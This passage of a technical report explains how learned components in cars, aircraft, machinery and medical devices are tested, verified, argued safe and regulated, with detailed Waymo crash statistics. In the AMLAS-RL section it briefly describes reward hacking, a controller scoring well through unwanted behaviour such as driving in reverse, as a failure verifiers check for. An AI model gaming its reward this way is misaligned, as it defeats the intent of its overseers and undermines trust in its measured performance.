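Many manufacturers avoid learning in service. They collect data from machines in use, retrain the network elsewhere and release it as a new frozen model. The National Academies committee warns that small changes to the data, the parameters or the surroundings can have very large effects on a system's behaviour, and says that engineers need new methods for managing such changes. Nobody can prove a limit for a network that does not exist yet, unless something restricts its output. But the engineers do not have to repeat all the old work:

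| What the engineers replace | What remains valid | What they have to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Brake network, with a monitor and fallback | The proof that the fallback stops the car | Comfort and unnecessary stops |
| Brake network, without a fallback | The model of the brakes and road | The limits on the network's commands |
| Pedestrian detector | The limits on the brake network's commands | The detector's error limit and the monitor's switching distance |

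With a monitor and fallback, the engineers can replace the brake network every week without a new stopping proof. A new detector can change the distance at which the monitor must switch to the fallback. If the detector's error limit rises from 1.5 to 2 metres, that distance rises from 26.3 to 26.8 metres. A new brake network can cause the distribution shift described earlier, so the engineers should check that the old error data still represent how the car drives.

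When the brake network needs a new proof, a verifier can reuse part of the old one. Branch-and-bound leaves a record of how it split the box of inputs, and similar networks often need similar splits. Shubham Ugare and colleagues reused this record in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023), making verification 3.8 times as fast on average for ACAS Xu networks and 2.4 times as fast for image classifiers. Another method computes how far the new network's output can differ from the old one's. If the difference is never more than 0.1 m/s², the minimum of 6.1 can fall only to 6.0, and the old stopping proof still holds. For a network as small as the brake controller, a new proof may take only seconds, so reuse matters more for larger networks.

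Engineers can test a new version of the detector on stored images with known distances instead of driving the 199 calibration approaches again. As before, these images must be separate from the training data. If the engineers try 20 detectors and release the one that does best on the stored images, its errors will also look too small, so they need fresh recordings for the final check.

Developers should also run regression tests, which check that the new version still handles cases the old one handled correctly. Suppose a car's old pedestrian detector missed ten people in 10,000 recorded approaches and the new one misses eight. The new detector misses fewer people overall, but five of those eight may be people the old one detected. If all five use wheelchairs, the update has made the car more dangerous for them. Regression tests can find such failures only in recorded situations.

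Staged release limits the harm from failures that the tests miss. If the company first installs the update in ten of its thousand cars, those ten will meet about 3,000 pedestrians in a month. An update that fails once in 1,000 approaches would fail about three times, compared with 300 if every car had it. But after a month without failures, the company could be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. The target is 10,000 times stricter, so a staged release cannot replace the proof.

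If the update fails, the company can restore the previous version, and the old guarantee applies again if its assumptions still hold. If the company has since fitted weaker brakes or moved the cameras, the old network may be unsafe too. Engineers therefore need to keep the network, its proof and a list of compatible parts together. They also have to decide before the release which failures or near misses will trigger a rollback. Regulators may want to approve these rules in advance, as the FDA can for changes to medical devices.

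## Measuring what the proofs leave open

The proof that the car stops takes several numbers as given. On a dry road, the brakes must reach a deceleration of at least 6 m/s² within 0.3 seconds, and the detector may overestimate the distance by at most 1.5 metres. Engineers can check the brakes cheaply on a test track, but the detector is much more expensive to check because the most important error to measure is missing a pedestrian entirely, which a good detector hardly ever does.

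Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, write the failure rate of a network as a sum over every input x that it could meet in use:

failure rate = Σ O(x) × e(x)

The probability that the network gets its next input wrong is the sum of O(x)e(x) over all possible inputs. O(x) is the operational profile, the probability that x is the next input, and e(x) is 1 if the network gets x wrong and 0 otherwise. Nobody can calculate this sum for a pedestrian detector, because that would require knowing O and e for every possible image. Engineers have to estimate it by drawing encounters at random from the conditions of use and counting the failures.

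### What a clean run of tests shows

As in the earlier estimate of 15 million approaches, the chance that n independent tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ if the true failure probability is p. At 95 per cent confidence, the largest plausible p is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives the rule of three:

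p ≈ 3/n

Demonstrating the target of 10⁻⁷ failures per encounter therefore takes 30 million tests without a failure. The fleet of a thousand cars, at 10,000 encounters a day, would need more than eight years to complete them. One failure raises the number of tests to 47 million, and two raise it to 63 million. Conformal prediction needed only about 10 million approaches for the same rate, but it guarantees that rate only on average over calibration sets, not with 95 per cent confidence.

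A car that only just meets the target will probably fail this test. At a true failure rate of 10⁻⁷, the expected number of failures in 30 million encounters is three, and the chance of seeing none is 5 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, the car needs a failure rate about 28 times lower than the target. The encounters must also be independent. Perception errors persist from one image to the next, so 30 million images of the same street do not count as 30 million encounters.

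Demonstrating the aviation figure of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour this way is impractical. It would take 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft or 342 years for a thousand.

### Three arguments about the limits of testing

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA published the best-known version of this calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also considered two ways to avoid the long tests it implies. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate, but the extrapolation would have to cover several powers of ten, and they found that this method also needs impractically long tests. The other is to run several programs written by separate teams and let them outvote a faulty one. This works only if the programs fail independently,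 and Butler and Finelli argued that nobody can establish independence by experiment at such low failure rates. They could cite a 1986 study in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They asked what a failure-free record says about the future. If an observer starts with no opinion, treating every failure rate as equally likely, then after t hours without a failure the chance of another s hours without one is:

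t / (t + s)

A thousand hours without failure therefore justify only even odds that the next thousand will also be free of failure. Anyone who wants to be nearly certain that a whole fleet will run without failure for its lifetime must already have had strong beliefs about its reliability before the test began. Littlewood and Strigini considered whether good development methods, experience with similar programs, redundancy and formal proof could justify such beliefs, and judged that these could add only modestly to what testing supports.

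Both papers are about whole programs whose failures are hard to trace to a cause. The braking car is easier to assess, because its proof leaves only a few quantities to measure, such as grip and detector error. But the detector is itself the kind of program Littlewood and Strigini had in mind, and it lacks the written specification that helped with theirs.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied the arithmetic to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, which the same fleet would need 400 years to drive. Kalra and Paddock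 assumed a small test fleet, and commercial robotaxis have since driven much further than such a fleet would.

### When the detector and the fallback fail together

Redundancy can reduce the amount of testing enormously. Suppose a fallback with its own radar fails in one encounter in 10,000, independently of the camera. The detector may then fail in one encounter in 1,000, and the two together still meet the target:

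10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷

Showing a rate of 10⁻³ takes only 3,000 failure-free tests. Showing the fallback's rate takes another 30,000, but the total is still only about a thousandth of 30 million.

But if the fallback also fails in 1 per cent of the cases where the detector fails, the combined rate is 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵. That is a hundred times the target, even though each part passed its own test.

This can happen without any shared hardware or software. Suppose a parked van half hides the pedestrian in 1 per cent of encounters. The camera misses one in ten of these pedestrians and the radar one in a hundred, and neither misses anyone in the open. Overall, the camera fails at 10⁻³ and the radar at 10⁻⁴, as before. Both sensors fail only when a van hides the pedestrian, so even if their misses in those encounters are independent, both fail in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ of all encounters.

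To meet the target, the fallback may fail in at most one of every 10,000 detector failures. Checking this takes 30,000 detector failures with the fallback working every time, and at one detector failure per 1,000 encounters, collecting them takes 30 million encounters. Testing for independence on the road therefore takes as many encounters as testing the whole car, as Butler and Finelli argue. Engineers can reduce the number of encounters needed by provoking failures on a test track. For example, they can put a dummy behind a van, confirm that the camera misses it, and check whether the radar detects it. The result is valid only if the staged failures resemble those that occur in traffic.

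### Testing only what nobody can prove

A method by Vin and colleagues lets engineers combine proofs, manufacturers' guarantees and simulated tests in one calculation. Their braking system takes the median of three distance sensors, and each component has a contract. The perception system must report the distance to within a stated error, the controller must brake fully below a danger threshold, and the vehicle must then slow by a given amount. Engineers can prove the controller's contract and measure the vehicle's. For perception, they need to test only the conditions that the sensor guarantees do not cover. With the same amount of computation, this gave a stronger guarantee than testing the whole system at once.

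If a proof covers 90 per cent of the braking car's encounters, for example, all the car's failures must occur in the other 10 per cent. The car is allowed one failure per million of those encounters, so 3 million tests without a failure are enough. This reduces testing only where engineers can choose the conditions, as in a simulator. On the road, they would still have to drive through 30 million encounters to collect 3 million that the proof doesn't cover.

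### Making rare events common

Rare-event simulation creates dangerous encounters deliberately and then corrects for their frequency. The usual method, importance sampling, estimates the failure rate from N simulated encounters as:

p ≈ (1/N) Σ fail(xᵢ) × π(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here fail(xᵢ) is 1 if the car fails in encounter xᵢ and 0 otherwise, π(xᵢ) is how likely that encounter is in reality, and q(xᵢ) is how likely it is in the simulator.

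Suppose a child runs out between parked cars in one real encounter in 10,000, and the car fails in one in 1,000 of those encounters and in no others. Its failure rate is then 10⁻⁷ per encounter. A million ordinary simulated encounters would probably include no failures. If the simulator makes a child run out in half of them, the engineers will see about 500 failures. Each failure is weighted by 10⁻⁴/0.5, or 1/5,000, so the estimated rate is 500/5,000 divided by a million, which is 10⁻⁷.

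A related method, splitting, estimates the probability of a collision from a series of increasingly near misses. Engineers first estimate how often the final gap falls below, say, 5 metres. They then restart many simulations from those moments to see how often the gap falls below 3 metres, and repeat this with smaller gaps until it reaches zero. If a tenth of the runs in each of seven stages reach that stage's gap, the probability of a collision is 10⁻⁷, and a few thousand runs per stage will give a fair estimate of it.

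In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Shuo Feng and colleagues trained the simulated traffic around a car to create dangerous situations. They also drove a real automated car on test tracks among virtual vehicles. They report that the trained traffic made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

The speed depends on knowing π. If children actually run out in one encounter in 2,000, the failure rate in the example is five times the estimate, and no amount of simulation will reveal the mistake. The method also finds only failures that the simulator can produce. Assuming that the simulator can produce the relevant failures is reasonable for a planner that receives exact positions, but weak for a camera-based detector, which may fail on some pattern of light or clothing that the simulator never produces.

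### Counting what the engineers already believe

Bayesian methods start from a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before testing, and update it with the results. Suppose that proofs and simulations make the engineers 90 per cent sure that the car fails at a rate of 10⁻⁷, and that otherwise it fails at 10⁻⁶. A test without a failure is slightly more likely at the lower rate, so each one raises their confidence in that rate. They can be 95 per cent sure of it after 830,000 such tests, rather than the 30 million they would need without a prior.

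Most of this saving comes from assuming that the failure rate cannot lie between the two values. If the worse car fails at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷, the engineers need about 7.5 million tests without a failure. If it fails only slightly more often than the better one, hardly any practical number of tests will distinguish them. Some researchers therefore use the least favourable prior consistent with what the engineers are willing to claim. Xingyu Zhao and colleagues applied this approach to automated cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019).

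For ordinary software, assessors can also estimate the probability that the program has no faults at all, and a long run without failures then raises that probability. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that this works for machine learning, because failures are too easy to find and a perfect model seems unlikely to exist. The argument still works for a simple fallback system that only brakes.

### Designing and certifying with the same data

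Engineers usually keep test data separate from training data. As *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) explains, setting aside more data for testing makes the design worse because less is left for training, but setting aside less makes the guarantee looser.

The scenario approach avoids this split. The engineers choose the controller settings that perform best while satisfying the requirement in all N recorded scenarios. Marco Campi and Simone Garatti proved in 2008 that, for convex problems (those in which any blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable), the failure probability is at most ε with confidence 1 − δ, where ε solves:

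Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = δ, with i running from 0 to d − 1

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios out of N, and d is the number of settings. With one setting, the formula reduces to the rule of three. With ten, the limit is 15.7/N instead of 3/N, because a design with more freedom can fit the recorded scenarios more closely without being safe in new ones. A neural network has thousands of settings and its training problem is not convex, so the formula gives no useful limit.

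Pick-to-Learn bases its guarantee on a count of examples instead of a count of settings. It trains the controller on a small part of the data and checks it on the rest. It then adds the example on which the controller violates the requirement most severely to the training set and trains again, repeating this until the controller satisfies the requirement on every example it did not train on. The guarantee is stronger when fewer examples are needed for training, because the others in effect serve as a test. The method works with any learning algorithm. Paccagnan and colleagues tried it on established benchmarks in reachability analysis, optimal control, safe synthesis and robust control, and report that in many of them it produced better designs and tighter guarantees than commonly used methods.

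Those experiments were numerical, and the theorem assumes that the examples are independent and come from the same distribution as future use. A month of summer driving in one city does not meet this assumption for a car that will also drive in winter. The rule of three also still applies when data are reused. With 1,000 recorded runs and 95 per cent confidence, no method that relies on the samples alone can guarantee a failure rate below about 0.3 per cent. Pick-to-Learn is therefore most useful where data are scarce and the target failure rate is moderate, as in tuning a robot's path. Guaranteeing the braking car's rate of 10⁻⁷ would still require tens of millions of runs.

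### What the robotaxi record shows

The largest body of evidence about a learned driving system in use comes from Waymo. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, according to data released on 24 September (Waymo, 2026). Waymo reports that its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury, and 95 per cent fewer with a serious injury or death, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. These figures include crashes regardless of fault.

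The table breaks down the injury crashes. Its last column follows from the counts, treating the human figure as exact.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 94 to 98% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 36 to 58% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 84 to 97% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 90 to 99% |
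| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 74 to 94% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 63 to 92% |

Rear-end crashes fell least, probably because careful driving does little to prevent a crash caused by the driver behind. An independent study of earlier data found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 per cent less often (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

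The pedestrian figure is closest to the braking example. Seven injury crashes in 271 million miles is about one every 39 million miles. The published data do not include how many pedestrians stepped in front of the cars, so nobody outside the company can convert this to a rate per encounter. The rate would meet the target of 10⁻⁷ if the cars had to brake for a pedestrian at least once every four miles.

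Waymo's figures imply about three serious crashes, against 58 expected. That is a large reduction, but three crashes are too few to measure it precisely. They are compatible with a true average of anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, which puts the reduction between about 85 and 99 per cent.

Waymo did this analysis itself, though its researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals and anyone can download the data. The company raises its figure for human drivers' injury crashes to allow for the 32 per cent that drivers do not report. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent, instead of 82.

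Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports a more basic criticism, that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo's reply is a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, almost the same reduction as when compared with all human-driven cars. This is good evidence against the criticism, although Waymo took part in that study too.

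The independent study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that researchers began with 736 crashes of automated cars from several companies between 2021 and 2024. They judged that only 22 per cent were serious enough for an ordinary driver to report to the police. Driverless Waymo cars were involved in 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles, a rate 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers. Allowing for chance alone, the reduction could be between about 59 and 75 per cent, and the researchers' judgements about which crashes to count add further uncertainty.

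The overall figure combines cities with very different results. The crash rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4 per cent higher. On its own page, Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco results are compatible because Waymo counts only injury crashes, covers a later period and adjusts for the busier streets its cars use. But the estimate depends heavily on which crashes are counted and which benchmark is used. The institute could not calculate a rate for any other company because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

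### What the record can say about deaths

Waymo's total mileage is now close to RAND's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only to a record without deaths. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit him and drove off (Arizona Daily Star's *Data* describes the incident report). Nothing in that account suggests the Waymo caused the crash, but a comparison that ignores fault has to include it. Even if it were the only fatal crash, the data would be compatible with a rate of up to 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles, above the national rate of 1.09 that RAND used.

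Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to test for a difference in deaths, and it counts deaths among serious injuries. A car with far fewer serious crashes probably also kills fewer people, but this inference could fail if the few remaining crashes were unusually violent.

### Averages over changing software

Waymo's 271 million miles combine the results of all its software releases, because dividing them would leave too few crashes for each. The newest release may have driven only a small part of the total. Human drivers in the areas where Waymo operates have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so a new release would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show on its own that it is no worse. If Waymo replaces the release sooner, it has to rely on regression tests and proofs instead.

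Software fixes can also fail. In November 2025, Austin's school district listed 19 times that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. In one case, a pupil who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Waymo had told the district it had fixed the software, but at least five violations followed. A year later, the federal road safety regulator was investigating nearly 3,000 cars, and most of the violations had come after the announced fix (The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

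The averages do not show this failure. In Austin, the company reports 84 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers and no serious ones. Those statistics count an illegal pass of a school bus only if the car hits someone, and encounters with school buses are a tiny share of all driving. A separate requirement for school buses, with its own count of violations, would have exposed the problem after a few dozen encounters.

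The comparison excludes motorways because Waymo's data page covers only surface streets. In June 2026 the company recalled 3,871 cars after at least 13 had driven into closed motorway construction zones (Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch*, 2026). Eight more cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo then restricted where its cars could drive, but three more entered closed lanes on 9 November (Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*). None of these 11 incidents caused a collision, but California barred the cars from its motorways, and Waymo stopped using motorways nationwide.

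Investigating a single crash can reveal more than the average does. In May 2026, a Waymo car stopped at the hand signal of a police officer directing traffic. Passing vehicles then hid him from view. Once the junction ahead looked clear, the car drove on without his permission and hit another vehicle. Tiền Phong reports that the software had recognised the signal but did not reliably keep obeying it once the officer was out of sight. The car would have passed a test that scored its detector image by image, because it read the signal correctly whenever the officer was visible.

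## Presenting the evidence to regulators

The braking car's engineers now have a verified brake network, brake measurements from the track, 199 calibration approaches for the detector and a fallback that takes over at a set distance. An official deciding whether to approve the car needs to know how these fit together and what would show that they no longer do. Engineers explain this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

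### Claims, evidence and defeaters

In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Until then, British rules had mostly specified what equipment operators had to install. New regulations in 1992 instead required each operator to identify its platform's hazards and argue that it controlled them, so that inspectors could challenge the argument.

A safety case starts from a main claim and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. It also includes an argument for why the evidence supports the smaller claims and why these together support the main one. A good case lists its defeaters, the findings that would make it fail. A defeater can contradict a claim, for example if the car hits a pedestrian. It can discredit the evidence, for example if someone finds calibration images in the training data. It can also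 show that the evidence doesn't support the claim, for example if the proof covers an older version of the network.

For the car, the main claim could be that on dry, mapped city streets in daylight, at up to 15 m/s, it fails to stop for a pedestrian in at most one encounter in ten million. It depends on these conditions:

| What must hold | Evidence before release | Check in service | Defeater |
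|---|---|---|---|
| The brakes reach 6 m/s² within 0.3 s | Track tests | The car records its deceleration in every hard stop | A weaker hard stop on a dry road |
| The brake network commands at least 6.1 m/s² at reported distances up to 30 m | A verifier's proof | At start-up, the car compares the installed network with the verified one | A mismatch, or a bug in the verifier |
| The fallback takes over at a reported distance of 26.3 m | Calculation, and tests with deliberate faults | The car logs every switch | A late switch |
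| The detector overestimates distance by at most 1.5 m | 199 calibration approaches | The car compares camera and radar | A larger error on any approach |
| The detector misses no pedestrian | Recorded encounters and rare-event simulation | The radar looks for people the camera missed | A missed pedestrian |
| Nobody first appears too close for the car to stop | Traffic observations, and lower speeds beside parked cars | The car logs the distance at which each person first appears | A first appearance inside the stopping distance |
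| The road is dry and the light is good | Tests of the rain sensor and camera | The same sensors | The car drives on in rain |

The evidence is weakest for the detector, because the calibration methods support its error limit only at the 95 per cent level. More work on the brake network cannot make up for this, so the engineers have to weaken the main claim or add a sensor that rarely fails at the same time as the camera.

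People who write a safety case usually want the system approved, which can bias them. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. Listing defeaters helps against this bias only if someone independent looks for them.

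### AMLAS and reinforcement learning

The best-known method for writing the part of a safety case about a learned component is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021. It has six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces a piece of the argument and the evidence for it. For the car, the requirements stage would turn "stop before the pedestrian" into a limit of 1.5 metres on the detector's error. In the data stage, the engineers would argue that their images are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. If the detector fails verification, they return to an earlier stage.

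AMLAS assumes that developers train on a fixed dataset, but in reinforcement learning the controller generates its own data by acting. In AMLAS-RL, Imrie and colleagues therefore replace the datasets with three plans for training, the developers' own tests and verification. A separate team writes the verification plan, which the developers may not see while they build the controller. Both teams have to look at sequences of actions, because a single action is rarely safe or unsafe in itself. They also have to check for reward hacking, in which a controller earns a high score by behaving in an unwanted way, such as always driving in reverse.

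In the worked example, a simulated delivery vehicle had to reach its goal before its energy ran out in at least 60 per cent of missions, hit an obstacle in at most 10 per cent, and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. It passed the developers' 1,000 trials, with a success rate of 60.2 per cent, as well as the verifiers' 500 random trials and a check of a probabilistic model that the verifiers built from another 5,000 trials. But in 250 trials that started close to the obstacle, it missed two of the requirements, with a success rate of 57.6 per cent and an average of 23.5 time steps in unsafe zones. Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the data stage.

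The example shows why verifiers should choose hard cases, but its statistics are too weak for a real safety case. With 1,000 trials, a result of 60.2 per cent is compatible with a true rate of 57 to 63 per cent, so the trials do not establish that the vehicle met the first requirement. The time limit appears to apply to every mission, but the teams compared it with an average. The developers' average of 15.9 steps is possible even if a quarter of missions lasted 40 steps. The printed formulas for the model check also swap the labels for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so taken literally they require a collision in at least 60 per cent of missions. The reported results suggest that this is an error in the write-up, but an assessor would have to catch it, because proving the wrong formula would not show that the vehicle meets the requirement.

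### Aviation

Regulators in every sector have to decide whether to demand mathematical proof, what to accept in its place, and whether a system may learn in service. Aviation authorities assign software a level based on how severe a failure could be, from A, where it could destroy the aircraft, to E, where it has no effect on safety. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, developers trace every line of code to a written requirement and test it. A supplement, DO-333, allows but does not require them to replace some of the tests with formal proofs.

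*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) explains why these methods do not carry over to neural networks. Developers of ordinary software measure how much of the code their tests exercise. A neural network uses all its neurons to some degree on every input, so a single test can reach 100 per cent coverage and reveal almost nothing.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does not yet have binding rules for machine learning. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for general specifications on trustworthy AI, in response to the EU's AI Act (EASA, 2026). The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, but not reinforcement learning, in systems that assist people or work with them, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*.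 Comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had yet to publish its responses, as AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports. EASA plans a second proposal to fit the general specifications into the rules for each field. Its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list 17 sets of rules to amend, from pilot licensing to drones.

Until those rules exist, applicants work from EASA's concept papers. EASA describes Issue 02, from March 2024, as a set of usable objectives rather than definitive guidance, but it can apply those objectives to a particular project through special conditions. In June 2026 EASA released a draft of Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation, and accepted comments until 12 August.

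The concept papers call for learning assurance, meaning evidence that the developers have found and corrected errors in the data and training, rather than a proof that the aircraft stays safe. This evidence includes tests on independent data and "quantifiable generalization bounds", which limit how much worse the network may do on new inputs. Developers can get such a bound by testing, but tens of thousands of samples bound an average error rate only to within about one percentage point, as with the landing aircraft. That may be enough for an advisory tool, but it is far too loose to show a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

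EASA handles this gap by restricting what networks may do. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it will at first accept no learned component at level A or B. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that certified environments do not permit continuous or online learning, and that developers must retrain offline and release each new model through a documented change process. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter rules. It told Halldale that black-box systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use, which would exclude most neural networks.

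The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proceeded case by case. Its 2024 roadmap restricts initial approvals to frozen models, which it calls "learned" rather than "learning" AI. The best-documented case is a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. It replaces a slower conventional algorithm and is at level D, because a bad recommendation does little harm and the pilot decides whether to follow it. The FAA and Collins recorded in an issue paper what evidence would show compliance, including the network's operating domain, training data and test results. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, say this shows that existing processes can certify such networks. However, agreeing on a method does not amount to approving the product, and a pedestrian detector has no conventional algorithm to supply the right answers for comparison.

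The FAA and EASA also differ on what to examine. The FAA wants measurements of the finished model, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes and how well the data cover the permitted inputs. It therefore worries that the planned international standard, ED-324/ARP6983, concentrates too much on the development process. A neural network verifier can directly provide some of the measurements the FAA wants. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the standard's publication date, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026. The first edition will cover only levels C and D. A separate report on what reinforcement learning would need is due in mid-2027.

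Approvals have come more slowly than the industry expected. Warwick reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that the Swiss company Daedalean expected certification by early 2025 for a camera system that warns pilots of other aircraft. When Scerri asked the company at the Paris air show in summer 2025 how it would certify its tools, it said it had developed a method with both authorities. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal European approvals by the end of 2025. EASA's September 2026 overview for Asian and Pacific authorities lists guidance and research projects but no approved system, though it might not mention every approval.

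### Roads

US manufacturers certify their own cars against federal safety standards, none of which specifies how well an automated system must drive. The standard closest to the braking example is a 2024 rule that requires new cars to brake automatically for pedestrians, with an original compliance date of September 2029. Testers check this with dummies at set speeds on a track, in daylight and darkness, so a car can comply without evidence of how it responds to people who look or move differently from the dummies.

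In Europe and Japan, an authority has to approve a vehicle type before it can be sold. In December 2021, Germany's motor transport authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which drives in motorway traffic jams, under UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping. Since 2022, the EU has also had approval rules for fully automated vehicles. The rules require the manufacturer to set an acceptable level of risk, with 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative figure. By the rule of three, showing this through driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death. A thousand cars, each driving two hours a day, would need 41 years. An authority that approves a car earlier is relying on an argument supported by simulations, track tests and audits of the manufacturer.

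A UN working group finished a broader draft regulation on automated driving systems in January 2026, for a vote in June. The draft relies on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, physical tests and reports from cars in service. Systems must meet the standard of a competent and careful human driver. A regulation adopted in June could not enter into force before January 2027, so no car has approval under it yet.

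Several voluntary standards help manufacturers prepare the evidence:

| Document | Status | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | International standard, 2022 | Covers hazards that arise although nothing has broken, such as a working detector that misses a pedestrian |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Publicly available specification, 2024 | Extends the car safety standards to AI, including its data, its safety argument and monitoring after release |
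| UL 4600 | US standard, third edition 2023 | Lists what a safety case for a driverless vehicle must address, but sets no pass mark |

Under ISO 21448, developers sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then try to make the known hazardous ones safe and find the unknown hazardous ones. None of the three documents requires a proof. ISO/PAS 8800 is provisional, since ISO must turn a publicly available specification (PAS) into a full standard or withdraw it within six years.

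UN Regulation 156 makes it difficult for a car to keep learning in use, although European law does not forbid it. The manufacturer has to assess whether a software update affects anything the authority approved and, if so, get the approval extended before releasing it. A brake controller that changed its own software every night would need a new assessment for each change, unless the original approval covered every change it could make.

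### Robots and machinery

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, is unusual in dealing directly with machines that learn. It covers safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, such as a learned system that stops a robot before it touches someone. Manufacturers may certify most machines themselves, but for these functions they need an assessment by a notified body, an independent testing organisation designated by a national government. The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term includes a network that stopped learning before sale.

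The regulation permits learning within limits. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and the machine may not change its own settings or rules, even in a learning phase, if this could create a hazard. The machine must also stay within its defined task and movement space and record data on its safety decisions. The limits on learning resemble those for the car whose learning may change the braking command by at most 10 per cent. A manufacturer could meet the requirement to avoid hazardous changes by proving that every permitted change is safe, or by putting a fixed safety filter after the learned controller.

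The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment did not postpone the Machinery Regulation, so for at least 18 months notified bodies will assess learned safety functions without the AI Act's product duties in force, and probably without the harmonised standards that would specify what evidence is sufficient.

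None of the available standards strictly requires proof. IEC 61508 comes closest, because it highly recommends formal proof for software at its top integrity level, and developers who omit it must justify the omission. At every level above the lowest, the same standard advises against using AI to correct faults. The limits on separation and contact in the robot standards apply to any type of controller, and integrators show compliance by calculation and measurement.

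### Medicine

The FDA requires evidence that a device is safe and effective, or about as safe and effective as one already on the market. It has authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices based on bench tests and clinical studies. Most are for reading medical images. Until recently, manufacturers had to apply again to make a significant change to such a device.

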